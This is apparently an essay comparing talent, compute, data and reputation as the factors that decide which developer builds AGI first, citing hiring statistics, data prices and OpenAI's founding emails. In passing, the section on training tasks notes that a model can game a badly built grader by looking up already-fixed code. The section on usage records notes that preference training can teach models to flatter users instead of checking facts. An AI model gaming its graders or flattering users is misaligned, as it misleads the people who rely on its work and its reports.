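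Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has kept rising since then, which fits the first part of his claim. He also concedes a good deal to the compute view, telling Patel that compute becomes one of the big differences between companies when they all work within the same paradigm.

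Patel asked how SSI, with less compute than its rivals, could tell which of 50 ideas was the next transformer. Sutskever answered that SSI had raised $3 billion, and that larger companies devote much of their compute to serving customers and much of their research effort to product features. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever replied that OpenAI divides its budget among many projects. If SSI spent all its money on a single line of research over three years, it would spend $1 billion a year, and OpenAI could spend about as much on each of five or six. That would be enough for SSI to test its idea properly, but OpenAI could test several, which is an advantage when nobody knows which idea is right.

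The venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital made a similar argument in its essay *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. According to the essay, the cost of training seemed to have reduced the field to five finalists in 2024. A year later there were new competitors, including SSI, DeepSeek and Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. All three claimed talent rather than the scale of their compute as their main advantage. Sequoia attributed this to compute becoming more abundant, which left talent as the bottleneck. That premise looks weaker in 2026, when even Anthropic has run short of compute.

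Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, gave a different version of the talent argument in a 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. He expected rivals to copy DeepSeek's published methods, but thought the team's know-how and culture would be harder to reproduce. "More investments do not equal more innovation," he said; otherwise, big firms would already have monopolized innovation. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention cut memory use to 5–13% of what the common design needs. It began with one young researcher who wanted to try an alternative, and the company then formed a team that spent months making it work. Liang said most of his researchers were new graduates, doctoral students or people a few years out of university, and that any of them could use the training chips without approval. If he is right, a well-run company can produce its own experts, so a rival's ability to hire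 famous ones matters less.

### Why good researchers gather

Strong researchers have reasons to join other strong researchers. Colleagues catch mistakes and suggest better experiments, and the leading company usually has the best model to build on. *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI, includes this effect. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents lessons from 43 games. In 2019 the game's developers saw that research talent had concentrated at DeepMind, whose breakthroughs made other talented people want to join. They used this observation in designing the game, so the games don't independently confirm it.

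The players' choices are somewhat more informative. Those running technology companies often used their turns to recruit researchers, including from competitors, and prioritized projects that would attract more. However, the game combined researchers, data and compute into one measure of research capacity, so these choices don't show that players valued researchers more than compute. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues also think that since 2019, the rise of OpenAI, Anthropic and others has weakened the idea that one laboratory would gather all the talent, and that compute has become a dominant source of unequal power.

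Clusters of researchers can also change employers together. *What makes people say no to a $100 million job offer* (MacLellan, 2025) reports that about 20 OpenAI employees followed Murati to Thinking Machines. Sequoia notes that AI researchers, unlike many athletes, don't have long contracts, so a competitor can approach them at any time. A lead in talent is therefore less secure than a lead in data centres the developer owns.

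A good researcher is worth more when their methods will run on more compute. Anthropic has recently been spending on compute and infrastructure at a rate of about $40 billion a year. A researcher who made all of that spending 1% more productive would be worth about $400 million a year. The same improvement would be worth $40 million a year to a developer with a tenth of the budget. The developers with the most compute can therefore justify the highest offers, which makes it hard to treat talent and compute as separate explanations.

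### Who is gaining researchers

The most detailed recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company, which gave them to Fortune in August 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies and counted how many joined each company for every one who left.

| Developer | Arrivals per departure | Period | Average yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
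|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

Google DeepMind's ratio had been about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023. The company made almost half of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but fewer than a fifth by 2025–26. Of the people who left in the twelve months before the study, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

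The ratios partly measure how fast a company is growing. Arrivals have to replace everyone who leaves and supply all the growth, so

arrivals per departure = 1 + growth rate / departure rate

where both rates are shares of the staff at the start of the year. Using the average growth rates in the table, Anthropic's ratio implies that about 7% of its staff left in a year, and OpenAI's that about 21% did. If Anthropic had kept that 7% but grown only as fast as Google DeepMind, its ratio would have been about 4.7 rather than 22. Anthropic does seem to keep its people better than its rivals do, but much of the gap in the table comes from rapid hiring. People who joined a few months ago have also had little time to leave.

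The Google DeepMind figure needs particular care because Zeki compiled the data in August, before the third quarter ended, and a single quarter can be unusual. Zeki also describes a net loss of specialists in large language models and multimodal systems, because they made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of joiners. But if two people joined for each one who left, the company gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so their number grew even as their share of its staff fell.

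These findings rest on public profiles, which may miss people, and the count leaves out managers and executives. Google DeepMind did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Still, well-known departures are consistent with the findings. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer who helped lead work on Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported both moves in the same week. Two more AlphaFold researchers soon followed Jumper. In August the long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start a company called Discovery Loop. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, had left earlier in the year to found Ineffable Intelligence,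 which raised $1.1 billion in its first round.

Current and former staff told Nolan that the reasons for the departures included cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before their stock-market listings, and frustration with Google's position in the race. Hurd, Zeki's founder, adds that the losses coincided with tighter publishing rules. Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers to stop competitors benefiting from them. Secrecy may therefore protect existing methods but drive away researchers who could find new ones. Rivals also have more reason to hire those researchers because they can no longer read about the work.

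The best-documented pay figures are from 2025. MacLellan reports that multiple sources confirmed signing bonuses of $100 million and yearly packages at least that large. That summer, Andrew Tulloch of Thinking Machines turned down an offer from Meta, reportedly worth $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputes the figure. Others refused offers because they expected shares in a smaller company to be worth more or believed in its mission. In China, DeepSeek reportedly made investors in its first outside funding round promise not to recruit its employees, according to GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026).

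### What researchers say limits their work

In 2022, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed American AI researchers about what held their work back. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones. When asked what had made their most significant recent project succeed, 90% of respondents rated specialized knowledge, talent or skills very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. If their budget doubled, 52% would first hire researchers or engineers, while about a fifth would first buy compute. Respondents also rejected and abandoned projects for lack of people more often than for lack of compute.

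Respondents expected compute to matter less in future. While 59% strongly agreed that it had driven progress over the previous decade, 40% expected it to do so over the next. The figure for better algorithms rose from 31% to 53%, while the figure for more researchers in the field hardly changed, from 32% to 35%. Respondents seem to have expected progress to come from better ideas rather than from more people.

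These answers are weaker evidence about frontier developers than they first appear. Two-thirds of respondents worked in universities, and all of them answered before ChatGPT came out. Respondents who used the most compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often put it first in their budgets, and frontier developers use far more than almost anyone in the sample. Musser, the lead author of CSET's report, urged policymakers to consider the whole field rather than "a few important but anomalous language models", but the race to AGI is mostly about those models. CSET itself cautioned that researchers might overrate the importance of researchers, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes in its summary.

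Nobody seems to have repeated these questions with the people who now build frontier models. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence later asked 475 researchers a related question, and 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to HackSignal's *AI Researchers Challenge Industry's Compute-Heavy Path to AGI*. That supports Sutskever's view that important ideas are missing, but it doesn't show that the company with the best researchers today will find them or be able to keep them to itself.

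### Whether talent follows compute and success

Zeki's counts don't measure quality, since the inventor of a major method counts the same as any other research engineer. Supporters of the talent view can answer that companies know the leading researchers well and have offered some of them $100 million or more. Those offers are good evidence that companies believe individuals matter, but companies can misjudge people, and with a huge compute budget, even a small chance of improvement is worth paying for. Jennifer Chatman, who studies organizational culture at Berkeley, told MacLellan that building strong teams is more sustainable than relying on stars, whose departure can do serious damage. If she is right, steady flows of staff are better evidence of a company's prospects than famous names.

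Success may also attract talent. Nolan's interviews support this, since staff gave Google's position in the race as one reason for leaving. The timing at Anthropic gives some support to the opposite view, that talent leads to success. Its ratio of 22 to 1 dates from 2025, when OpenAI had more chips and more revenue, so the researchers arrived before Anthropic's model took first place in Epoch AI's general ranking in June 2026. But Anthropic's revenue was already growing very fast in 2025, so recruits could see that the company was doing well and its shares might become valuable. Google still had a model near the top of the rankings in November 2026, after three years of worsening staff figures. The effect of its losses may take longer to show, because people who have since left helped build its recent models.

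A more serious difficulty for the talent view is that both the transformer and reasoning models came from companies with a lot of compute. Sutskever replies that the discoveries needed little compute. AlexNet ran on two graphics chips, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he compares to about two of today's. He adds that OpenAI's o1 reasoning model arguably did not need especially much either. But these are all experiments that worked, and researchers with more compute can also run many that fail. Sutskever also agreed with Patel that the transformer became the standard design only after people had validated it at larger and larger scales.

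Chinese researchers have also described how limited compute constrains their work. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said OpenAI was free to explore future designs while Chinese teams needed most of their chips for current projects. He thought the scarcity also forced Chinese teams to improve their algorithms. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that DeepSeek researchers can spend half their time on projects they choose, but only as long as compute is available.

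In July 2026 Liang appeared to put much more weight on computing power than he had two years earlier. He told investors that all the differences with the United States in "talent, model capabilities, and applications" come from differences in computing power, according to meeting minutes cited by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that, days after the comments went viral, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round. If the quotation is genuine, a prominent believer in talent now thinks computing power helps produce talent. He had a reason to stress the shortage, because his listeners' money could buy chips. But he had already said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem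 was export bans on advanced chips rather than money, so his view may have changed less than it seems.

The history of the transformer is also a problem for the compute view. Google had enormous computing resources and employed the transformer's inventors, but it published their design, and OpenAI made better use of it by building ChatGPT. Shazeer, one of the inventors, now works for OpenAI.

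## The case that data decides

People who think data decides the race expect the developer with the best exclusive data to reach AGI first. Their argument is stronger for some of the four main kinds of data than for others. Public text is web pages and code that anyone can collect. Private stores are data that companies hold from their other businesses, such as Google's YouTube videos and search records, Meta's social networks and the posts on X. Usage records show what people do with a developer's own AI products. Training tasks are problems that a developer buys or builds, usually with expert answers and automatic scoring of a model's attempts.

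### Kai-Fu Lee's prediction

The best-known version of this view was about countries rather than companies. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist and former president of Google China, argued that AI was moving from an age of discovery, which favoured brilliant researchers, to an age of implementation, in which competent engineers were enough and vast quantities of data mattered most (Fortune, 2018). He told a forum that September that if data were oil, China would be Saudi Arabia, according to *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018). According to the China-Britain Business Council's account of his argument, Tencent and Alibaba alone had over a hundred times as much payment data as PayPal. NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the ‘AI superpowers’ war against the US* reports his prediction that China could overtake the United States in business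 AI in as little as two years.

Eight years later, American companies still make the leading general-purpose models. Lee's argument suited the AI of its time, which mostly learned one narrow job from many records of it. Payment records can teach a model whom to lend money to, but they are little help in learning to write a program. Language models learned mainly from text and code, which American developers could collect from the public web as easily as Chinese ones. Roach (2023), an economist, pointed out that these models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which left China's leaders with a dilemma.

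DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that came closest to OpenAI in early 2025, grew out of a hedge fund and had no payment app or social network. The age of discovery had not ended either, since the models that contradicted Lee's prediction use the transformer, which Google researchers had published only a year before his book.

### The shortage of public text

Public text gave no developer much of a lead, because they all had it. That text may now be running short, and the current argument that data decides starts from this shortage. If every developer has already trained on the same web pages, a developer can gain a further advantage only from data that its rivals don't have.

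*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimated when the largest training runs would use up the supply of text. The 2024 revision put the text on the searchable web at about 510 trillion tokens. Only 10–40% of it is good enough to train on, but a developer can usefully train on that part several times, so the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens and had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would grow fortyfold in about four years and reach the limit in 2028. The full range of estimates is 2026 to 2032, partly because nobody knows the size of the web precisely.

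Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could also train on their private text, but Villalobos and colleagues calculate that all the text on social networks and messaging apps would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Social networks hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) tokens in total, and messaging apps hold about the same amount, but no single company has all of it.

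A company that could double its supply of usable text would reach the limit nine or ten months after its rivals, assuming the same 2.4-fold growth. The extra time could be valuable in a race this close. To gain it, though, the company would need private text as useful as web pages, and the researchers think social-media posts are probably much worse.

They also expect legal challenges, since people didn't expect a company to train AI on their private messages. *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026) reports that SpaceX has already told investors about an inquiry by Ireland's Data Protection Commission into the use of Europeans' personal data, including children's, in Grok's features on X.

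### Tasks with expert answers

Developers now spend heavily on training tasks, which help models learn skills that they learn poorly from ordinary text. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers about training environments. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, together with the actions a model can take in it. Each task adds an instruction, such as to build a table of revenue by region, and a grader, which might compare the table with a reference solution.

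As in the training of reasoning models, the model attempts each task many times. It learns only if some attempts succeed and others fail, because the training method compares them. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%. At 2%, a model that makes 64 attempts has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. The grader also has to be hard to fool. In a badly built coding task, for example, the model can look up a later version of the program in which engineers have already fixed the bug.

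For work without a single right answer, experts write the grading rules. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. She asks questions based on cases she has seen and corrects misleading or unsafe answers. Mercor, the company that manages her work, uses tens of thousands of experts and pays them up to hundreds of dollars an hour.

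Mathematics work pays less. circe's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a student who sets problems for a model, finds the first wrong line in its reasoning, corrects it and lets the model continue. It usually takes up to three or four corrections to reach a sound solution. If the model solves a problem too quickly, the student earns nothing.

Barber and Denain collected the following prices.

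| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200–2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the ordinary price |

*Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) reports that in September 2025 each leading developer was spending roughly $1 billion a year on data prepared for training. The same month, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments alone in the following year. A PitchBook analyst told Gold that the industry was worth at least $17 billion. These figures are hard to reconcile, since five developers spending $1 billion each would account for less than a third of the $17 billion.

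On any of these figures, a developer spends far less on data than on compute. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research compute in 2026. But the price of data may understate its importance, because good tasks make compute more productive. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize, a company that builds environments, which estimates that a developer uses about $2,400 of compute to train on each task. A bad $200 task could therefore waste twelve times its price in compute.

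Money isn't the main limit on supply, either. One founder said that experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and a researcher worried about how to stop contractors from using a chatbot. OpenAI has asked contractors to upload documents from their past and present jobs, with the confidential parts removed, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*, a Greek report on a Wired investigation. An intellectual-property lawyer warned that this exposes a developer to great risk, because it relies on contractors to judge what is confidential.

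### Whether bought data stays exclusive

A vendor can sell the same task to several developers. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* identifies at least nine American data companies that sell to Chinese developers. Some of these developers reportedly buy exactly the products that Anthropic and OpenAI bought, because they know those products work. Exclusive rights prevent a vendor from reselling a task, but the vendor still learns which mistakes to avoid and can build something similar faster for its next client.

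The six largest Chinese developers together spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*. The figure is uncertain. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk traces it to two data entrepreneurs, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. If it's right, each Chinese developer spends on average about a twelfth of what Hovde reports for a leading American one, although the Chinese developers may waste less because they buy products that others have already tested.

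Chinese developers also have suppliers at home. *The race to create AI applications is creating demand for training data* (Feng and Cao, 2025) reported that China's regulators must approve any bulk export of data and that seven cities want to become centres for the data industry. American vendors face no serious restrictions on selling training data to China, so expert data probably moves more easily from the United States to China than in the other direction. This makes it hard for an American developer to build a lasting lead over Chinese rivals on purchased data. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told Forbes that data quality was the second most important factor in a model's competitiveness, after compute.

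### Making data with compute

A developer can also use its models to generate training data, known as synthetic data. Models can produce enough of it. In early 2024 OpenAI was reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. Over a year, that is close to the amount of high-quality text in Common Crawl, the large public collection of web pages that most open training sets draw on. But when developers repeatedly train models on model outputs, the outputs can become more alike and less realistic.

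Villalobos and colleagues found the best results in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who had won. Training environments allow something similar for office work. A developer can use a model's successful attempts as examples for the next model. A model that succeeds 2% of the time needs about 50 attempts to produce each example, so a developer with more chips can make more examples.

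Where answers are easy to check, a developer with more compute can use it to generate more good synthetic data. Expert judgement is harder to replace in areas such as medicine, where no program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. Even there, expert data may lose value as models improve. ChinaTalk expects that a developer wanting better slide presentations will eventually use a model like GPT-6 Astra to produce the examples, or even the training environment, rather than pay a vendor. Developers can also train on a rival's outputs, as Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes.

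### The loop from users to better models

Usage records are harder for a rival to buy or generate. They could also create a feedback loop, in which a better model attracts more users, whose activity gives the developer more data to improve the model further. If the loop were strong enough, a small early lead would keep growing.

In *Is knowledge power?*, the economists Hagiu and Wright explain why having more data often doesn't give a company a lasting advantage. Much depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. A smart thermostat soon learns what temperature its owner likes, so a company with years of records has little advantage over a newcomer. Returns last longer when rare cases matter. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy after a moderate amount of driving but need far more to reach 99.99%, and most of its value comes from that last improvement.

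The advantage a developer gets from data also depends on whether learning from one user helps others. A chatbot that remembers someone's preferences gives that person a reason to stay, but this doesn't help new customers or bring AGI closer. If a programmer's correction exposes a general weakness in the model, fixing that weakness helps everyone. Hagiu and Wright add that a lasting advantage requires data that stays relevant and has no cheap substitute, and improvements that competitors can't easily copy.

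Ordinary chatbot records don't meet these conditions well. Developers have long used records of which answers people prefer, but *Feeding the machine* calls these a crude signal. A model trained on them may learn to compliment the user rather than check its facts.

### The developers with the largest stores

The companies with the most private data have not always led. OpenAI launched ChatGPT without anything like YouTube or Google Search. Meta has its social networks, and according to SemiAnalysis it has absorbed most of Scale AI, once one of the largest data contractors. It has not produced a leading general-purpose model. SpaceXAI has the posts on X, yet Semafor notes that Grok has historically trailed its competitors at coding. OpenAI has far more chatbot users than Anthropic, but Anthropic overtook it in Epoch AI's ranking.

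This record counts against the idea that a large store of private data is enough, though it doesn't show that such data is useless. YouTube's data may help explain why Gemini models are relatively strong on images, but Google may instead have put more effort into that skill.

Hagiu and Wright give an example of why a huge store of data can be of little use for a new task. The start-up x.ai, which has no connection to Elon Musk's xAI, built an agent that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no relevant data, even though it had Gmail and Google Calendar, because none of those emails showed how a person responds to an agent. A company could get that data only by putting an agent to work and recording the replies.

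### What coding agents record

If Mortensen was right, the developers whose agents people already use have data that older collections lack. A coding agent writes and tests programs over many steps. Its records can include the request, the failed attempts, the test results and the programmer's later changes. These records are much closer to the work AGI would have to do than social-media posts are, and the tests often show whether the work succeeded. Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes AI coding software, can use such data to build training tasks.

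Returns to this data may also diminish slowly, because even a low error rate ruins many long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it will do so 90% of the time. The failures an agent must stop making to get from 99% to 99.9% are rare, so a developer with many users will collect far more examples of them than one with few. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably need to learn from interaction with the real world at some point to surpass human knowledge of it.

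SpaceX's purchase of Cursor is the clearest sign of what a developer will pay for such data. In April 2026 SpaceX secured an option to buy the company, and in June it agreed to pay $60 billion in shares, The Stack reported. In its filing, SpaceX described Cursor's records of prompts, repeated attempts and design decisions as valuable and said it expected them to improve Grok, according to *10 Reasons Why SpaceX Spent $60 Billion to Acquire AI Coding Startup* in International Business Times.

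The $60 billion also paid for much besides data. PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026) puts Cursor's annualized revenue at $2 billion and lists its engineers, product and customers among the things SpaceX would gain. Cursor's fundraising had valued it at $50 billion, so SpaceX paid a premium of about $10 billion. That premium is a better guide to what Cursor was worth to SpaceX in particular, but it also covers more than data.

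In July, SpaceXAI and Cursor jointly introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding and other agent work. *SpaceX Makes AI Advances, With a Little Help From Cursor* (Peers) counts it among SpaceXAI's first products of value to businesses. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that value came from usage data. Cursor had already trained promising coding models using reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and IDC (2026) argues that SpaceX's Colossus data centre lets it do so at the scale needed to compete with the best. On that account, SpaceX's chips were about as important to the partnership as Cursor's data.

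Like SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic have access to this kind of data. Cursor built much of its business on their models, and both companies have their own coding agents with many users. Usage data can give one of the three a lasting lead only if it has far more records than the others or much better ones, or if its customers let it train on more of their data.

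## The case that a reputation for benevolence decides

Customers are likely to share more data with a developer they trust, and trust may also help it get the other things it needs. AGI could give whoever controls it enormous power, or cause a catastrophe if its makers are careless. People who fear either outcome have a reason to work for, fund and buy from the developer they trust most to use AGI for the general good. Rivals who share the fear have a reason to let that developer go first, and governments have a reason to let it continue. On this view, a reputation for benevolence matters more than researchers, money or compute because it brings in all three.

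The argument holds only if people act on their trust even when they have to give something up, and if enough of them do so to change which developer reaches AGI first. Suppose trust gave a developer 10% more effective compute than an otherwise equal rival. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, the developer's lead would be ln(1.1)/ln(10) years, or about two weeks. Trust could decide the race only if it were that close, or if trust shifted much larger resources, such as a whole group of leading researchers or a rival's data centres.

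### The plan behind OpenAI

OpenAI's founders relied on this argument from the start. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now its chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join a project whose technology belonged to the world through a nonprofit, provided they got start-up-like pay if it succeeded. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

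That November Greg Brockman, another founder, drafted the announcement. He wanted to shift the discussion toward "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", and thought this was the best way to become a leading research institution. Musk also wanted a version for the general public, because he saw a lot of value in having people root for OpenAI. But he told Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract top talent. The draft included an admission that the pay was low and a hope that the goal and the structure would matter most to the best people in the field.

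The people who designed OpenAI's mission to attract recruits didn't trust the mission alone to keep them. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone there large counteroffers. He thought the staff cared about the mission, but he still asked Musk whether he could raise their pay. The next day OpenAI raised founding salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked each person to promise to ignore counteroffers.

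Openness was part of OpenAI's appeal to recruits. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that giving away AI research could be dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. But he called sharing everything "definitely the right strategy" for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI (2024) quoted this email in a post about its dispute with Musk, but left the remark about recruitment out of the main text. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* included it.

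Openness could also attract researchers who didn't care about the mission. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom pointed out that researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation with peers and future employers. The most capable young researchers have the most to gain, so a developer that wants them has a reason to be open that is "quite independent of any altruistic concern". He also warned that openness about science and code could narrow the gap between competitors just before advanced AI arrives, making each less willing to slow down for safety. Andrej Karpathy, then at Tesla, told Musk in 2018 that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free", since Google could copy any published advance and run it at a larger scale.

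In an email to Musk, Brockman called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". To keep it, he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a nonprofit, put more effort into safety, give governments unbiased advice and provide public goods to other researchers. He also wrote that OpenAI was losing people "pretty much only on comp" (pay). If he was right, OpenAI was losing people to companies that paid more even though its mission already appealed to them.

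### What the hiring figures show

Anthropic has since become the main example of a developer that attracts recruits because they trust it. Its founders included OpenAI executives who left in 2020 because they thought OpenAI was putting commerce before safety (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*). Anthropic says its mission is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can remove directors who fail to uphold that mission, although Lazzaro notes that nobody knows exactly how this would work.

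In a statement to MacLellan, Anthropic said that top researchers choose it because they want to build AI "for society's benefit". It also credited its research quality and record of breakthroughs, which a company without that mission could offer too.

The most-cited figures on this come from SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that analyzes hiring data. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, June 2025) reported them.

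| Developer | Retention of employees hired in the previous two years | Engineers who left for Anthropic for each one who moved the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | – |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | almost 11 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 8 |
| Meta | 64% | – |

OpenAI had lost about a third of its recent hires and Anthropic a fifth. The comparison with Google DeepMind supports the benevolence argument less, because that laboratory is owned by one of the world's largest companies and kept its recent hires almost as well as Anthropic did. Contracts may have helped, as Nolan reports that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that stopped some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months while it continued to pay them.

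Company size also affects how many engineers move in each direction. If OpenAI had twice as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both were equally likely to switch, two would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI. That would explain some of the 8-to-1 ratio but not most of it. Anthropic was also growing faster, so it had more job openings for its size.

SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) adds that 88% of people offered technical jobs at Anthropic accepted. It gives no source for the figure, and SignalFire produced the article with Nick Lewis, who ran Anthropic's recruiting for sales and related jobs. Lewis says that every candidate has an interview about culture and that Anthropic turns away even top-tier people who don't connect with its mission. This would raise the acceptance rate by screening out candidates who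 care less about the mission and might have refused an offer. The rate was even higher for sales and related jobs, at 95%. If fear of AGI were the main attraction, one would expect the engineers who build the models to accept at least as often.

Zeki's newer figures point the same way as SignalFire's, but they don't record anybody's reasons either.

### Telling mission from money

Many people who joined Anthropic would have had good reasons to do so even if they had never thought about AGI. Its revenue and the likely value of its shares were rising fast. Nolan reports that Claude had become a favourite with software developers, and that employees praised their freedom to choose their research. Fast-growing companies also offer faster promotion. All of these would produce the same movement of staff as a reputation for benevolence.

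Researchers who refuse a higher offer would be better evidence. Those who have done so cite both the mission and the hope that their shares will be worth more. Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto who has talked to some of them, told MacLellan he thinks those who cite the mission sincerely believe their work could shape the future of civilization. Fortune approached several people who had reportedly turned down huge pay packages, but none agreed to talk, so there is little first-hand evidence of how often each motive was decisive.

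OpenAI's early offers are a somewhat cleaner test, because a nonprofit had no shares of its own to give. According to Brockman's messages in *OpenAI Email Archives*, Facebook's AI laboratory had verbally offered Wojciech Zaremba about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI's founding team received $275,000 plus stock in Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman ran. Brockman valued the stock at roughly $260,000 a year, so Zaremba seems to have joined for less than half of Facebook's offer. But Brockman also estimated that the stock would be worth about six times as much after eight years, which would make OpenAI's package the better one for someone willing to wait and take the risk.

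Other candidates would give up only so much pay. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was very close to accepting OpenAI's offer but worried about such a large pay cut. Musk told Brockman to "go higher". The mission seems to have let OpenAI hire people for less than they could earn elsewhere, which would have helped a new laboratory a great deal. This advantage is smaller when competitors can offer $100 million.

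Resignations after broken promises also help to separate mission from money as a motive for changing jobs. In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he and Sutskever led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. He said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune had reported that OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised. Leike then joined Anthropic in a job that, according to Lazzaro, sounded almost identical. Since the work hardly changed, his opinion of the two employers is the most natural explanation for the move, although his pay at each is unknown.

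Leike specialized in safety, so he had more reason than most to care how a developer treats it. For the benevolence argument to explain who reaches AGI first, the people who design and run the largest training runs would have to make similar choices. Anthropic's plan to list its shares could test this. Once employees can sell their shares freely, they will no longer have to stay for money they have already earned, and those who stay without large new grants will more plausibly be staying for the mission.

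### Investors and customers

OpenAI raised enough money on its reputation to start a laboratory, but not nearly enough to build AGI. Its nonprofit collected less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to OpenAI. Anthropic now spends about as much as those donations combined on compute and infrastructure in little more than a day.

The need for compute changed the founders' plan. In February 2016 Sutskever thought that large clusters of chips helped but mattered less than top people, whom a good mission could attract. By July 2017 he wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible and expected hardware spending to grow exponentially. The founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than they thought a nonprofit could raise.

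Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that the people he had talked to had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite for investments". Two months later Shivon Zilis, an associate of Musk's, reported that four or five large companies might invest in exchange for a capped return, and seemed willing "just for access reasons". They wanted to be close to the technology and did not need to trust OpenAI's aims. Supporters of the benevolence argument can answer that the researchers these companies wanted access to had joined because of the mission. That is probably true, but it implies that trust is most valuable at the beginning, before a developer has anything to sell.

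Reputation brought OpenAI some cheap compute. In 2016 Microsoft offered it $60 million of computing for $10 million and wanted OpenAI to promote Microsoft's cloud service in return. After Musk objected, Microsoft dropped that condition. Musk thought not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than the $50 million discount.

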